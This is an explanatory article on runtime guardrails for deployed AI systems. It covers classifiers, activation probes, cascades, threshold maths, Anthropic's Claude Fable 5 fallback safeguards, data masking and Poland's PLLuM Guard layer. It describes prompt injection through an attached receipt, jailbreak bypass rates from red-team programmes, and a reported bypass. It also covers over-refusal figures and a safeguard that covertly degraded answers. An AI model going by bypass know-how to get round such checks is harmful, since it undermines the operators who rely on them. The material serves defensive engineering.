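# Runtime guardrails for deployed AI systems and how organisations adopt them

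## What runtime guardrails are and where they sit

A runtime guardrail is a technical control, separate from a model's training, that filters, constrains or monitors an AI system while it is in use. A simple guardrail might blank out card numbers in a chatbot's replies. A more complex one might hold a payment that an AI system proposes until an employee approves it. Every guardrail applies a policy, which states in writing or code what to allow, block or flag. Many guardrails use a classifier, a model that scores how likely a text, image or action is to break the policy, and act when the score reaches a chosen threshold. Others apply fixed rules, such as a limit on refunds, without using a model.

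A developer trains an AI model, and a deployer puts an AI system into use for its staff, customers or citizens. For example, a bank that builds a customer-service assistant on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic is a deployer.

### What the term leaves out

Developers also train their models to behave well, mainly by having people rate answers and adjusting the model towards those they prefer. This training changes the model itself, whereas a deployer can add, tighten or remove a guardrail without retraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes safeguards during use as "a second line of defence". Such safeguards are useful partly because even a well-trained model can fail in situations unlike those in its training data.

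Testing before release is also separate from runtime guardrails. Testers look for failures, and the developer or deployer decides what to do about them, perhaps by installing a guardrail. But testing does not itself stop failures while customers are using the system, including those caused by inputs that no tester thought of.

A company's written policy on AI use may set out which tools staff can use and which data they must keep out of them, but it works only to the extent that staff read and follow it. A guardrail can enforce some of the policy's rules automatically, for instance by stopping customer records from leaving the company's network, but it can't replace rules about who is accountable for a bad decision.

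The system prompt, the standing instructions that the deployer gives the model at the start of each conversation, is a borderline case. It sits outside training and shapes behaviour during use. Microsoft called such prompts useful but not enforceable in its June 2026 announcement of the Agent Control Specification, an open standard for checks on AI systems that act. Its reason was that the model receives the instructions in the same stream of text as the user's words and any material the system retrieves. The model may not follow them, so it makes sense to count a system prompt as guidance and to reserve "guardrail" for controls that still work when the guidance fails.

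Some governments use "guardrail" in a different sense. The Australian Government's *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) consists of ten "guardrails" for organisations that develop or deploy AI. The first, according to the Australian Government's *The 10 guardrails*, is to set up and publish an accountability process, which includes naming an overall owner for AI use and planning staff training. These are management principles, and an organisation could fully follow the first without running any technical controls. In October 2025 the government published simplified guidance built on six "essential practices" instead.

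### Origins

Runtime guardrails resemble two older practices. Online platforms were using classifiers to screen users' posts well before chatbots became common, and software engineers had long used monitors to catch running programs that violated a specification. The first widely used guardrail tools for language models came in 2023, when NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for programming what a chatbot may discuss and do, and Meta released Llama Guard, a classifier for prompts and responses. In *Beyond Training*, a survey of the controls available while a model is running, Ansari (2026) counts both as foundational, along with Google's later ShieldGemma.

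These early tools mostly dealt with text going into and coming out of a model. *Towards AI-Safety-by-Design* (Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 32 papers on runtime guardrails and criticised this narrow focus, since the systems already included databases, external tools and other software. It lists sixteen actions a guardrail can take, including familiar ones such as blocking, filtering, flagging and logging. Others, such as keeping a backup process running, are closer to ordinary reliability engineering, which suggests that the field was still using the term "guardrail" loosely.

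Guardrails then had to do more with the spread of AI agents, which take actions through software tools as well as producing text. Microsoft's 2026 specification defines eight points in an agent's run, from start-up to shutdown, at which a check can take place.

### One request to a bank's assistant

An invented example shows what those checks involve. A customer writes to a bank's assistant that a shop has charged her twice for a £240 purchase. She enters her card number, attaches the shop's emailed receipt and asks for the second payment back. The assistant is an agent because it can read the bank's refund rules, look up her transactions and request a refund from the payment system.

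A guardrail can act on a prompt before anything reads it. The bank's software records which account is logged in and how many messages that account has sent in the past minute, so the guardrail can slow down or refuse an account that is flooding the service.

The next guardrail, the **input check**, examines the message itself. It can let the message through, block it, redact the card number, or rewrite the request to add context the model needs. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Guardrails and human review*, gives the example of a customer-support agent whose input check blocks requests for help with maths homework. The deployer can run the check before the main model starts, which adds a delay, or alongside it, which saves time but means the model may have begun work on a request that the check then rejects.

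**Retrieved documents.** The assistant now gathers the refund rules, the list of transactions and the receipt. The first two come from the bank's own systems, but the receipt comes from outside and could contain a prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material an AI system reads to make it act against its operator's or user's wishes. Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. A guardrail at this point can inspect each document and its source, then discard the document, remove a suspicious passage or flag it for review. The earlier check on the customer's message won't catch an injection in the receipt if it didn't cover the attachment.

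A guardrail placed around the model can inspect the full text sent to the model and its raw response. It may also have access to some of the model's intermediate reasoning, although Ansari found that developers differ in how much they reveal, with some offering only summaries. If the guardrail detects a possible problem, it can send the request to another model. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, passing certain biology questions to a less capable model. A bank might similarly send fraud reports to a simpler assistant that can take down details but has no access to payments.

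**The proposed tool call.** To move money, the model has to produce a tool call, which is a request to run a program, query a database, send a message or take some other action. Here the call names the refund tool, an amount of £240 and a destination account. A guardrail can compare the amount with the transaction list and the destination with the card the customer originally used, then allow the call, deny it or ask a person to decide. When a person is asked, in the procedure OpenAI describes, the software records an interruption instead of running the tool, saves its place, and resumes the same run once someone has approved or rejected the action. This checkpoint is the most consequential because the assistant has only read and written text until now.

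After the tool runs, its result goes back to the model, and a guardrail can inspect that result too. If the payment system returns more of the customer's record than the answer requires, the guardrail can redact the rest.

The **output check** examines the assistant's draft reply before the customer sees it. In an example from *Towards AI-Safety-by-Design*, a customer asks for an account balance, and the guardrail withholds the figure and directs the customer to the secure app. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which proposes a framework for keeping agents to their intended function, this check is the final enforcement point and may stop a bad reply even after an attack has influenced the agent. But it cannot reverse a refund that has already gone to the wrong account.

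**The reply and the log.** As the customer receives her answer, the system records her message, the documents it used, the tool call and each guardrail's decision. The log does not stop problems as they happen, but without it the bank would struggle to work out why a refund went wrong, or to notice that a check had been blocking honest customers for weeks. The log also needs protection, because unredacted messages can contain card numbers.

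Actual products do not always cover this whole route, so a deployer can easily have a guardrail in place and still leave the refund step unguarded. Microsoft's Foundry platform offers four checkpoints (user input, tool call, tool response and output), but the two for tools are still in preview. A guardrail assigned to an agent also completely replaces the one on the underlying model. If the agent's guardrail has no control for violent content in tool calls, nothing scans those calls for it, however strict the model's own guardrail is. OpenAI's toolkit has similar limits when several agents work in a chain: input guardrails run only for the first agent, and output guardrails only for the one that produces the final answer. OpenAI therefore advises programmers to put checks next to the tool that carries out the action.

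### Missed cases and false alarms

A guardrail can fail by letting through something that breaks the policy or by stopping something acceptable. Its detection rate is the share of policy-breaking cases it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of acceptable cases it blocks or flags.

Both rates need to be read alongside the number of requests of each kind. Suppose the bank's assistant receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 100 break the policy. A guardrail with a detection rate of 95% catches 95 of them. If its false positive rate is 2%, it also blocks 198 of the 9,900 acceptable messages. About two-thirds of the messages it blocks are therefore acceptable, even though both rates look good. Unnecessary blocking of this kind is usually called over-refusal, whether it comes from a guardrail or from the model's own training.

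Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also stops more innocent requests, while raising it does the reverse. The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives an unusually open account of one such choice. The company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In August 2026, after rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, Anthropic reported that biology-related diversions to the weaker model had fallen by about 85% in its tests. Retraining like this can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, which moving the threshold cannot do. A bank would probably weigh these errors differently at different checkpoints, tolerating some false alarms on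 large refunds but very few on questions about opening hours.

Better engineering will not always remove both errors. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model that can produce any finite string of text, a guardrail can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. A ban on printing sixteen digits in a row meets this condition, but a ban on printing programs that would run forever does not, because no general method exists for deciding whether a program will stop. The proof does not show how often guardrails err in practice.

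### Who installs them

Developers, cloud providers and deployers can all install guardrails, and a single request may pass through those of all three.

A developer's guardrails tend to address the dangers that worry the developer most. In *Classifier Fallback & Billing*, a guide on Anthropic's developer platform, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain that automated checks run on every request to Fable 5. At launch, those checks blocked requests in three areas: offensive cybersecurity, biology, and attempts to extract the model's summarised thinking. These areas do not include business errors such as sending a £240 refund to the wrong account.

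Cloud providers, which rent out access to models, usually offer more general protection. Microsoft assigns a default guardrail to models on its platform and lets customers build their own from controls for hate, violence, personal information, prompt injection and other risks. Customers need Microsoft's approval to switch off harmful-content detection altogether. Ansari found that four large suppliers each provide protection differently. Amazon sells a configurable filtering layer, and Google lets customers set blocking thresholds for separate categories of harm. OpenAI provides a free classifier that customers can call before or after the model, and Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers. A deployer's protection may therefore change when it switches supplier.

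The deployer has the strongest reasons to add its own guardrails, since it knows things that the others do not. The bank knows its refund limits, its legal duties and which customer is logged in. Microsoft's specification makes a related argument that context matters, because a classifier often examines an isolated piece of text, without information about which tool is about to run or what the agent has already read. The same message to an outside address may be harmless at the start of a session but a serious leak after the agent has opened a confidential file.

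The need is greater with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. OpenAI warns in the documentation for its gpt-oss models that in some contexts businesses will have to add safeguards to match those built into its hosted services. The deployer also decides whether any guardrail runs at all, so Ansari rates most controls of this type as dependable only where the deployer cooperates. They are therefore better suited to catching mistakes and misuse by others than to restraining a deployer with bad intentions.

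A deployer can avoid building everything from scratch by configuring its cloud provider's controls, writing fixed rules for its own tools, or routing all of its traffic through a gateway. A gateway is a service between applications and AI models that applies the same guardrails to all traffic. OpenAI has also released gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that takes a written policy and a piece of content and classifies the content under that policy. The deployer decides how to act on the result.

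## Classifiers that screen prompts and responses

Developers need a written policy that defines violations before they can train a safety classifier. The policy usually sorts requests into categories of harm, and it needs to describe acceptable requests that resemble violations as well as clear violations. Anthropic's policy for the cybersecurity classifier on Claude Fable 5 is a detailed public example with four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are routine work for professional security testers but dangerous when criminals do them. Low-risk dual uses include scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign uses include debugging and managing patches. Anthropic wants the classifier to block prohibited and high-risk requests and allow benign ones. The classifier also blocks a large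 fraction of low-risk requests to leave a margin for error.

The developer then gathers examples and labels each one as acceptable or not. People can label real conversations, but serious violations are rare in ordinary traffic, so developers often have a language model write synthetic examples based on the policy. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the company started its cybersecurity data with a set of violating exchanges, altered them to resemble the attacks that worried it most, and repeatedly added new attacks from an automated tester. It gave extra weight to long tasks for agents, which it considered the most likely route to widespread abuse. Acceptable examples matter just as much, because without enough harmless questions about viruses, a classifier may learn to treat the word "virus" as a sign of a violation.

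Training usually starts with a small existing language model. For each example, the model produces a score between 0 and 1, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to bring that score closer to the example's label. Engineers then test the classifier on examples they kept out of training. Once the classifier is in use, other software compares each score with the threshold and blocks, flags or diverts any prompt or response that scores at or above it.

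### Choosing the threshold

The best threshold depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Suppose the score is a calibrated probability *p*, so that among all messages scoring 0.2, about 20% really do break the policy. Write c_FP for the cost of blocking an acceptable message and c_FN for the cost of missing a violation. Blocking the message has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, because the block is a mistake only if the message was acceptable. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when

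p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP,

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If missing a harmful message is as bad as blocking an innocent one, the threshold for blocking is a 0.5 probability of harm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 0.01. The guardrail then blocks even messages that are 99% likely to be innocent, which is uncomfortable but follows directly from treating a miss as so much worse.

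The formula fails if the scores are not calibrated, and raw scores often aren't. Suppose that half of the training examples were violations, but only one message in 1,000 is a violation in real use. A deployer who read a score of 0.9 literally would think the message was 90% likely to be a violation. That score meant odds of 9 to 1 in the training data, but in real traffic the odds become 9 to 999, a probability of just under 1%, which is slightly below even the 0.01 threshold.

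The harm from classifier errors is also hard to estimate, especially when the feared outcome is a biological weapon. Developers can instead set a limit on the share of conversations they are willing to refuse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calibrated most of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. This is easy to do by ranking the scores and setting the threshold just below the top 0.1%. It also makes comparisons between classifiers fairer. But it leaves the harm from a miss unstated, and someone still has to judge whether 0.1% is the right limit.

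### Fixed categories and custom policies

Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, both early classifiers, come with categories that their developers chose. Llama Guard labels a prompt or response "safe" or "unsafe" and names the category violated. The probability it assigns to "unsafe" can serve as a score. The first ShieldGemma covered sexually explicit material, hate speech, harassment and dangerous content. In 2025 Meta released Llama Guard 4, which classifies both text and images, and Google released ShieldGemma 2, which focuses on images.

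These classifiers are quick because they produce only a short verdict, and a deployer can install one without collecting data. But a general list of harms leaves out most of what a particular business cares about. A bank may never see a request about weapons but may worry a lot about its assistant giving unlicensed investment advice. Llama Guard accepts an edited list of categories, although its training data reflects the original one.

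A policy-reading classifier, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, takes the deployer's own rules as part of its input. The bank could write a page defining investment advice, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and if the legal department objected, change it the same afternoon without retraining the model. The model also writes out its reasoning before the verdict, which helps staff see which sentence of the policy caused a bad decision.

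That flexibility takes more time and computing power, because the model has to process the policy and reason about it for every item. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, it acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples could still do better on complex risks. NVIDIA's later Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning model also accepts custom policies, and lets the deployer switch off the written reasoning when speed matters more. A policy-reading model probably makes most sense for rules that change often or have few examples. Even then, the deployer needs some labelled cases, at least to check whether the model interprets the policy as intended.

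### Probes inside the model

Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard work on text, while a probe works on the main model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token (a word or part of a word). The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score. The main model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation.

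*NEUROFILTER* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) applies this method to privacy. An AI agent that holds someone's records may share policy details with an insurance agent, but not information meant for a doctor. The wording of a request may not show whether it is appropriate, because that depends on who is asking and why. The NeuroFilter probe scores the activations from one layer of the model at the end of a prompt, and flags the prompt if the score reaches a threshold. For longer conversations, a second measure tracks how far the activations drift from turn to turn, so a gradual approach to private information can trigger a flag even if each message looks harmless. Das and Fioretto also found that the pattern marking a privacy violation differs between contexts, so a deployer would probably need a new probe for each kind of privacy rule.

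A probe can require far less computation than a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe using every layer of Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, or some 20,000 times as many. In their tests on weapons-related questions, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, but flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the two worked better than either alone, apparently because they made different mistakes.

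Probes are mainly a tool for developers, because customers of a hosted model normally cannot see its activations. Each new model also needs its own probe. A company that runs an open-weight model can build one, but should test it again after any further training, which may alter the internal patterns the probe depends on. Ansari notes that such fine-tuning can remove controls inside a model while leaving external ones in place.

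### Cascades

A cascade runs a low-compute check on everything and a high-compute check only on the cases the first check flags as doubtful. If the first check uses *a* units of compute, the second uses *b*, and a share *s* of traffic goes on to the second, the average compute per case is a + s × b. Suppose the first check uses 1% as much compute as generating the response, the second uses 25%, and 5% of traffic needs both. The average is 1% + 5% × 25% = 2.25%, compared with 25% for running the second check on everything.

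The idea of screening with a fast classifier first is older than language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to a 2001 system for detecting objects in pictures, in which a computationally light layer quickly rejected the vast majority of negative examples. OpenAI has used a version for biology, with a fast classifier that only decides whether the subject is biology.

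A cascade can miss a violation at either step. If the lighter first check forwards 98% of violations and the heavier second check catches 95% of those, the overall detection rate is about 93%. Engineers therefore set the first threshold low. This produces more false alarms, but a false alarm at that step only uses some computing time and doesn't block anyone.

The first step of a cascade can use most of the compute because it runs on every request. In one cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first classifier was about a third of the size of the second and passed roughly 10% of traffic on to it, but still accounted for about 77% of the total compute. Replacing the first classifier with a probe saved far more than a more efficient second classifier could have.

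### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have gone through most of these designs. A language model generates their training examples from a "constitution", a list of rules describing permitted and forbidden content. The classifiers are meant only to stop people from extracting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat a model's safeguards on most questions in a field.

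The first generation, published in January 2025, put one classifier on the prompt and another on the response. In Anthropic's automated test with 10,000 synthetic attacks, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Cunningham and colleagues report that a 23% computing overhead and a 0.38% refusal rate on real traffic limited the system's practical use.

Judging prompts and responses separately could also miss harmful responses that look innocent without the question. The successor, an exchange classifier, assesses each response together with the conversation that produced it. This was more robust but used 50% more compute, so the researchers turned it into a cascade and then replaced the first step with a probe. In the final version, the probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines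 the two scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

Paid testers tried to get each version to answer eight weapons-related questions. In the table below, a serious bypass means an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version tested by Cunningham and colleagues | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | Serious bypasses per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
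|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system: separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The "previous system" is a later implementation than the one with the 0.38% refusal rate, so it would be wrong to credit the probe with the whole fall from 0.38% to 0.05%. The compute figures are also relative to the previous system, not to the compute used to generate a response. If the previous system's overhead was close to the original 23%, the newest version would add a little under 1%, but this is a rough estimate.

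The evidence that the newest version needs less computation is stronger than the evidence that it is more robust. Testers found one serious bypass of it in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous system. At the previous system's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce between three and four, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The versions also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and the payments to testers during the testing programme. Still, nobody in the programme found a method that worked on all eight questions against the newest version in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the programme had found one that worked against the cascade of two classifiers, with considerable effort.

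The 0.05% figure for false alarms, or one query in 2,000, comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system recorded its decisions without enforcing them. Some of the flagged queries presumably did break the policy, so the share of acceptable queries flagged should be lower.

### The Claude Fable 5 safeguards

Anthropic used the same combination of probe and classifier for cybersecurity when it launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, but applied it to a much broader range of requests. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners because of its abilities in hacking and biology. The additional classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities through its outputs, and work on building frontier AI models.

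In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request went automatically to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. The API blocked flagged requests by default and gave a reason, but developers could turn on the fallback to Opus 4.8.

Falling back to a weaker model when a request is flagged lowers the best threshold for flagging, because a weaker answer is a smaller loss to the user than no answer. In the earlier example, a miss was 99 times as bad as a wrong block. If fallback makes a false alarm only a fifth as bad, the best threshold drops from 0.01 to about 0.002, assuming the weaker model can't do the harm in question. It then becomes reasonable to flag many more innocent requests.

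*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in Timothy B. Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, reports that asking Fable "What is protein?" the day after launch triggered a downgrade to a fallback model, though the same question soon got a normal answer. Anthropic had measured an over-refusal rate of 0.01% on sensitive but acceptable prompts sent through its API. However, that test covered its general usage policy, and a response from the fallback model may well have counted as an answer, so a low refusal rate can coexist with frequent downgrades.

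The downgrades also affected independent tests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the pass rate on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% for those diverted to Opus 4.8. The combined score of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks. A deployer in an affected field can't assume it will get the performance that made the model attractive.

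The evidence on detection is fairly strong, though most of it comes from Anthropic. The cybersecurity safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs of a test in which the model tries to exploit software flaws. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so the detection rate does not show how much an agent could accomplish before being blocked. In a public competition, about 100,000 attempts to break similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 produced no universal jailbreak and two successes on individual, simpler tasks, but participants could not use highly automated methods. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made faster progress. They got answers to single harmful questions within hours, and in about two more days they sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of agentic work, though not to complete long tasks reliably.

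Anthropic has since changed the safeguards several times. The first change was to the safeguard for frontier AI development, which originally acted without notifying users. According to the launch documentation quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, it would "limit effectiveness" through methods such as modifying the prompt. Researchers objected strongly, partly because they could no longer tell whether a poor answer was the model's best. Within two days, the company told Fortune (2026) that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted the whole category removed. Hidden intervention may give attackers less to learn from, but it also prevents honest users from noticing and reporting mistakes.

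Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that US export controls led the company to suspend Fable 5 for everyone on June 12, and that access returned on July 1. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier to block a bypass that Amazon had reported. The company said the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, which fell within the safety margin.

The August revision, by contrast, made the biology classifier less restrictive. Anthropic had experts inside and outside the company comment on the new rules, which describe harmless uses in detail. Fable 5 now handles most questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback, so the model is a poor choice for drug developers.

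Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the model is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which the earlier safeguards had partly blocked. The company kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking, but it reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that cybersecurity interventions per session fell by about 60% for some users. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his customers had wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

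Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current arrangement, which also covers Fable 5.2. Flagged requests about biology, chemistry and frontier AI development fall back to the newer Opus 5, while those about offensive cybersecurity still go to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning have no fallback. The classifiers check everything the model takes in, including files, search results and stored memories, so text that somebody else wrote can trigger a block on a user's request. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before producing any output, so users can be charged for harmless requests blocked by mistake.

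### Checking a response while it streams

Chatbots usually show a response as the model generates it. A deployer could hold back the whole response until a classifier has approved it, but the user might then wait a minute or more for a long answer. The alternative is to check the response in pieces.

The exchange classifier described by Cunningham and colleagues first scores the prompt, then scores the response in batches of tokens as they arrive. It evaluates each batch together with everything before it, storing earlier calculations to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation. A probe can produce a new score at every token. When a score crosses the threshold, the system stops the response, but the user keeps any text already displayed. Smaller batches, or a short delay before display, reduce the amount of harmful text that reaches the user.

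Frequent checks create more chances for a false alarm. If a response went through 50 independent checks, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false alarm would be close to 5%. Successive checks of the same response are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but the threshold still needs testing on whole conversations. Cunningham and colleagues also smooth the probe's scores so that one odd word is less likely to end a harmless answer. In training they average over 16 tokens, and in use they keep a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens.

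Training a streaming probe is also difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges rather than individual tokens. Two responses might open with the same harmless paragraph before one becomes dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe's score for that paragraph towards 0.5, since half of the examples containing it are labelled harmful. The researchers instead weight each token's error in proportion to exp(z/τ), where *z* is the smoothed score before it is converted to a probability and τ controls how sharply the weighting favours high scores. Low-scoring tokens have little influence on training, so the probe can score the opening as safe and respond only when the dangerous part begins. The weighting also penalises confident false alarms heavily.

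### Images and audio

Screening images requires a classifier that can process pictures and often the accompanying text as well. A photograph of a medicine bottle is harmless with a question about side effects but could be alarming next to a message about self-harm. Pictures can also contain writing, which a text-only check misses unless other software extracts it first. Even a single product may not cover images and text equally. When OpenAI added images to its free moderation classifier in 2024, only some of its categories applied to them.

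Generated images avoid the streaming problem because the system can check the finished picture before showing it. It makes sense for many deployers to check the prompt too, since that takes less computation than generating an image and discarding it. Video is harder to screen. A classifier that samples one frame per second can miss something that appears for half a second, and checking every frame multiplies the computation.

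The simplest way to screen audio is to transcribe the speech and run a text classifier on the transcript. This loses tone of voice and background sounds, and transcription errors can cause classification errors, which may be more common for speakers whose accent or language the software handles badly. A classifier trained directly on sound can pick up some of what a transcript leaves out, but it needs labelled recordings, which are harder to collect than text. Live conversation also limits the time available for checks. A voice assistant that writes its reply before speaking can check each sentence while the previous one plays, but a model that produces speech directly has to delay its audio slightly to leave time for the check.

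## Rules, data redaction and answer checking

Deployers also need guardrails against problems that a classifier for hate speech or weapons won't stop, such as a bank's assistant repeating a customer's card number or misquoting the refund rules. Some of these guardrails are much simpler than a classifier, while others use formal logic.

### Word lists and patterns

The simplest guardrail compares text with a list of forbidden words. The software usually converts the text to lower case and tidies the spacing, then blocks, deletes or flags any match. To catch text that varies, such as card numbers, programmers write a regular expression, which describes a pattern instead of exact characters. One for card numbers might match any run of 13 to 19 digits, with or without spaces.

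A pattern that looks for card numbers would also match many order numbers and tracking codes. The Luhn check, a calculation that every genuine card number passes, rules out most of them. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds up all the digits. The total is a multiple of 10 for every genuine card number, but also for about one in ten random strings of digits. If 1,000 tracking codes of the right length pass through the system in a day, the guardrail will still wrongly redact about 100.

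Rules like these are fast, and staff can see exactly why one fired. They typically fail because they don't account for meaning. A bank that bans the word "kill" will block a customer who wants to kill off a standing order, and will miss a threat worded differently. Word lists are also harder to maintain in a language like Polish, where nouns have seven cases in both singular and plural. The list needs every form of each word, or the software has to reduce words to their base form first.

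### Masking personal data

Names and addresses follow less regular patterns than card numbers. Presidio, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, therefore combines several recognisers, each for particular kinds of personal data. The card recogniser uses a regular expression and the Luhn check, while names usually require a language model trained to identify people and places. Each recogniser returns the type of data, its position in the text and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Nearby words can raise the score, so a string of eight digits scores higher when it follows "account number". The deployer sets the minimum score for acting on a match.

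A second component can then delete the value, hide all but the last four digits, encrypt it or replace it with a placeholder such as [PERSON]. With plain placeholders, "Anna owes Maria £50" becomes "[PERSON] owes [PERSON] £50", which no longer shows who owes whom. Numbered placeholders keep the two people distinct. The application keeps a table linking each number to the original name, sends the masked text to the model, and swaps the names back into the reply. An outside supplier then never receives the names, but the table is also sensitive and needs protection.

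The most serious failure is missing a value, because one missed name is enough to expose a customer. Names that are also ordinary words, such as Rose or Mark, are easy to miss. Restoration can also fail if the model alters a placeholder so that the software can't match it to the table. Masking sometimes removes information the model needs. For example, Polish past-tense verbs depend on a person's gender, which a bare placeholder hides. Even when every name is masked, a person may still be identifiable, as in a message about the only vet in a village.

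Another option is to rewrite the whole request. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) mentions PAPILLON, a system in which a local model writes a query for an outside model and leaves out the private data. This could protect someone who can be identified without a name, such as "the village vet", although the local model can also make mistakes.

### Dialogue limits and output validators

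NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails lets a deployer program how a conversation may proceed. The deployer uses its Colang language to write a few example messages for each kind of request and "flows" that set out what should happen next. A bank might give "Which fund should I buy?" and "Is gold a good investment?" as examples of requests for investment advice. The flow for these requests could be a fixed reply and an offer of an appointment with an adviser.

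When a message arrives, the software finds the examples closest to it in meaning, and a language model uses them to decide what kind of request it is. If a flow covers that kind of request, the flow determines the next step. Otherwise the main model can usually answer freely. Matching is the weak point of this process. "Should I move my savings before rates fall?" is arguably a request for investment advice, but the software may treat it as an ordinary question about savings accounts. A message that combines two requests can also trigger the flow for only one of them. The deployer can add examples to cover such cases, but only after noticing them.

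Guardrails AI, an open-source framework, mainly checks individual inputs and outputs with small programs called validators. Suppose the bank's assistant must produce a refund record with an amount, a date and a reason. One validator can check that the amount is a number below the refund limit, and another that the date exists. If a check fails, the deployer can have the software reject the output, correct it automatically, or send it back to the model with a description of the error.

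A record can be well formed and still wrong. An amount of £420 instead of £240 will pass if both are below the limit. Asking a model to repair a record can also introduce errors, since a model told that a date is missing may invent one. Accepting "unknown" as a value and limiting the number of repair attempts helps.

### Guard, the layer around Poland's PLLuM models

PLLuM is a family of Polish language models that a consortium of research institutions developed with government funding and first released in early 2025. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes the models' safety layer, Guard, which combines word lists, masking, validators and classifiers. Guard uses the Guardrails AI framework and runs as a proxy, so every request to the model and every response from it passes through Guard. It accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, so existing applications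 can use it without changes to their code.

Guard filters input and output on separate paths. It first detects whether the text is Polish, English or a mixture, then applies the validators for that language. A detector based on Presidio replaces names, addresses, phone numbers and national identity numbers with placeholders before the other filters run. A word and pattern filter blocks slurs and other banned expressions, and three classifiers trained on Polish data detect harmful content, erotic content and verbal aggression.

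If a complete response breaks a rule, Guard can send the model a "repair prompt" to revise or remove the offending part, and then check the new version. Deployers who want faster replies can use streaming mode, but Guard then can't repair an answer because the user has already read part of it. Instead, it checks each sentence before passing it on, and at the first violation it stops the answer and sends a refusal.

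An independent ethics board wrote 1,600 test items, 1,000 disallowed and 600 allowed, which the developers kept out of training. Guard's overall accuracy was 94%. The reported figures are consistent with Guard stopping about 92% of the disallowed items and wrongly stopping about 5% of the allowed ones. This is a respectable result, but if only one message in 100 broke the rules, Guard would wrongly stop about five allowed messages for every disallowed one it caught.

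The classifiers also varied in quality. The one for harmful content caught 94% of cases, while the one for verbal aggression caught 68%, and over a third of its alarms were false. The aggression classifier had far less training data than the one for harmful content, but the classifier for erotic content caught 86% with slightly fewer unsafe examples than the aggression classifier had, so aggression may just be harder to define.

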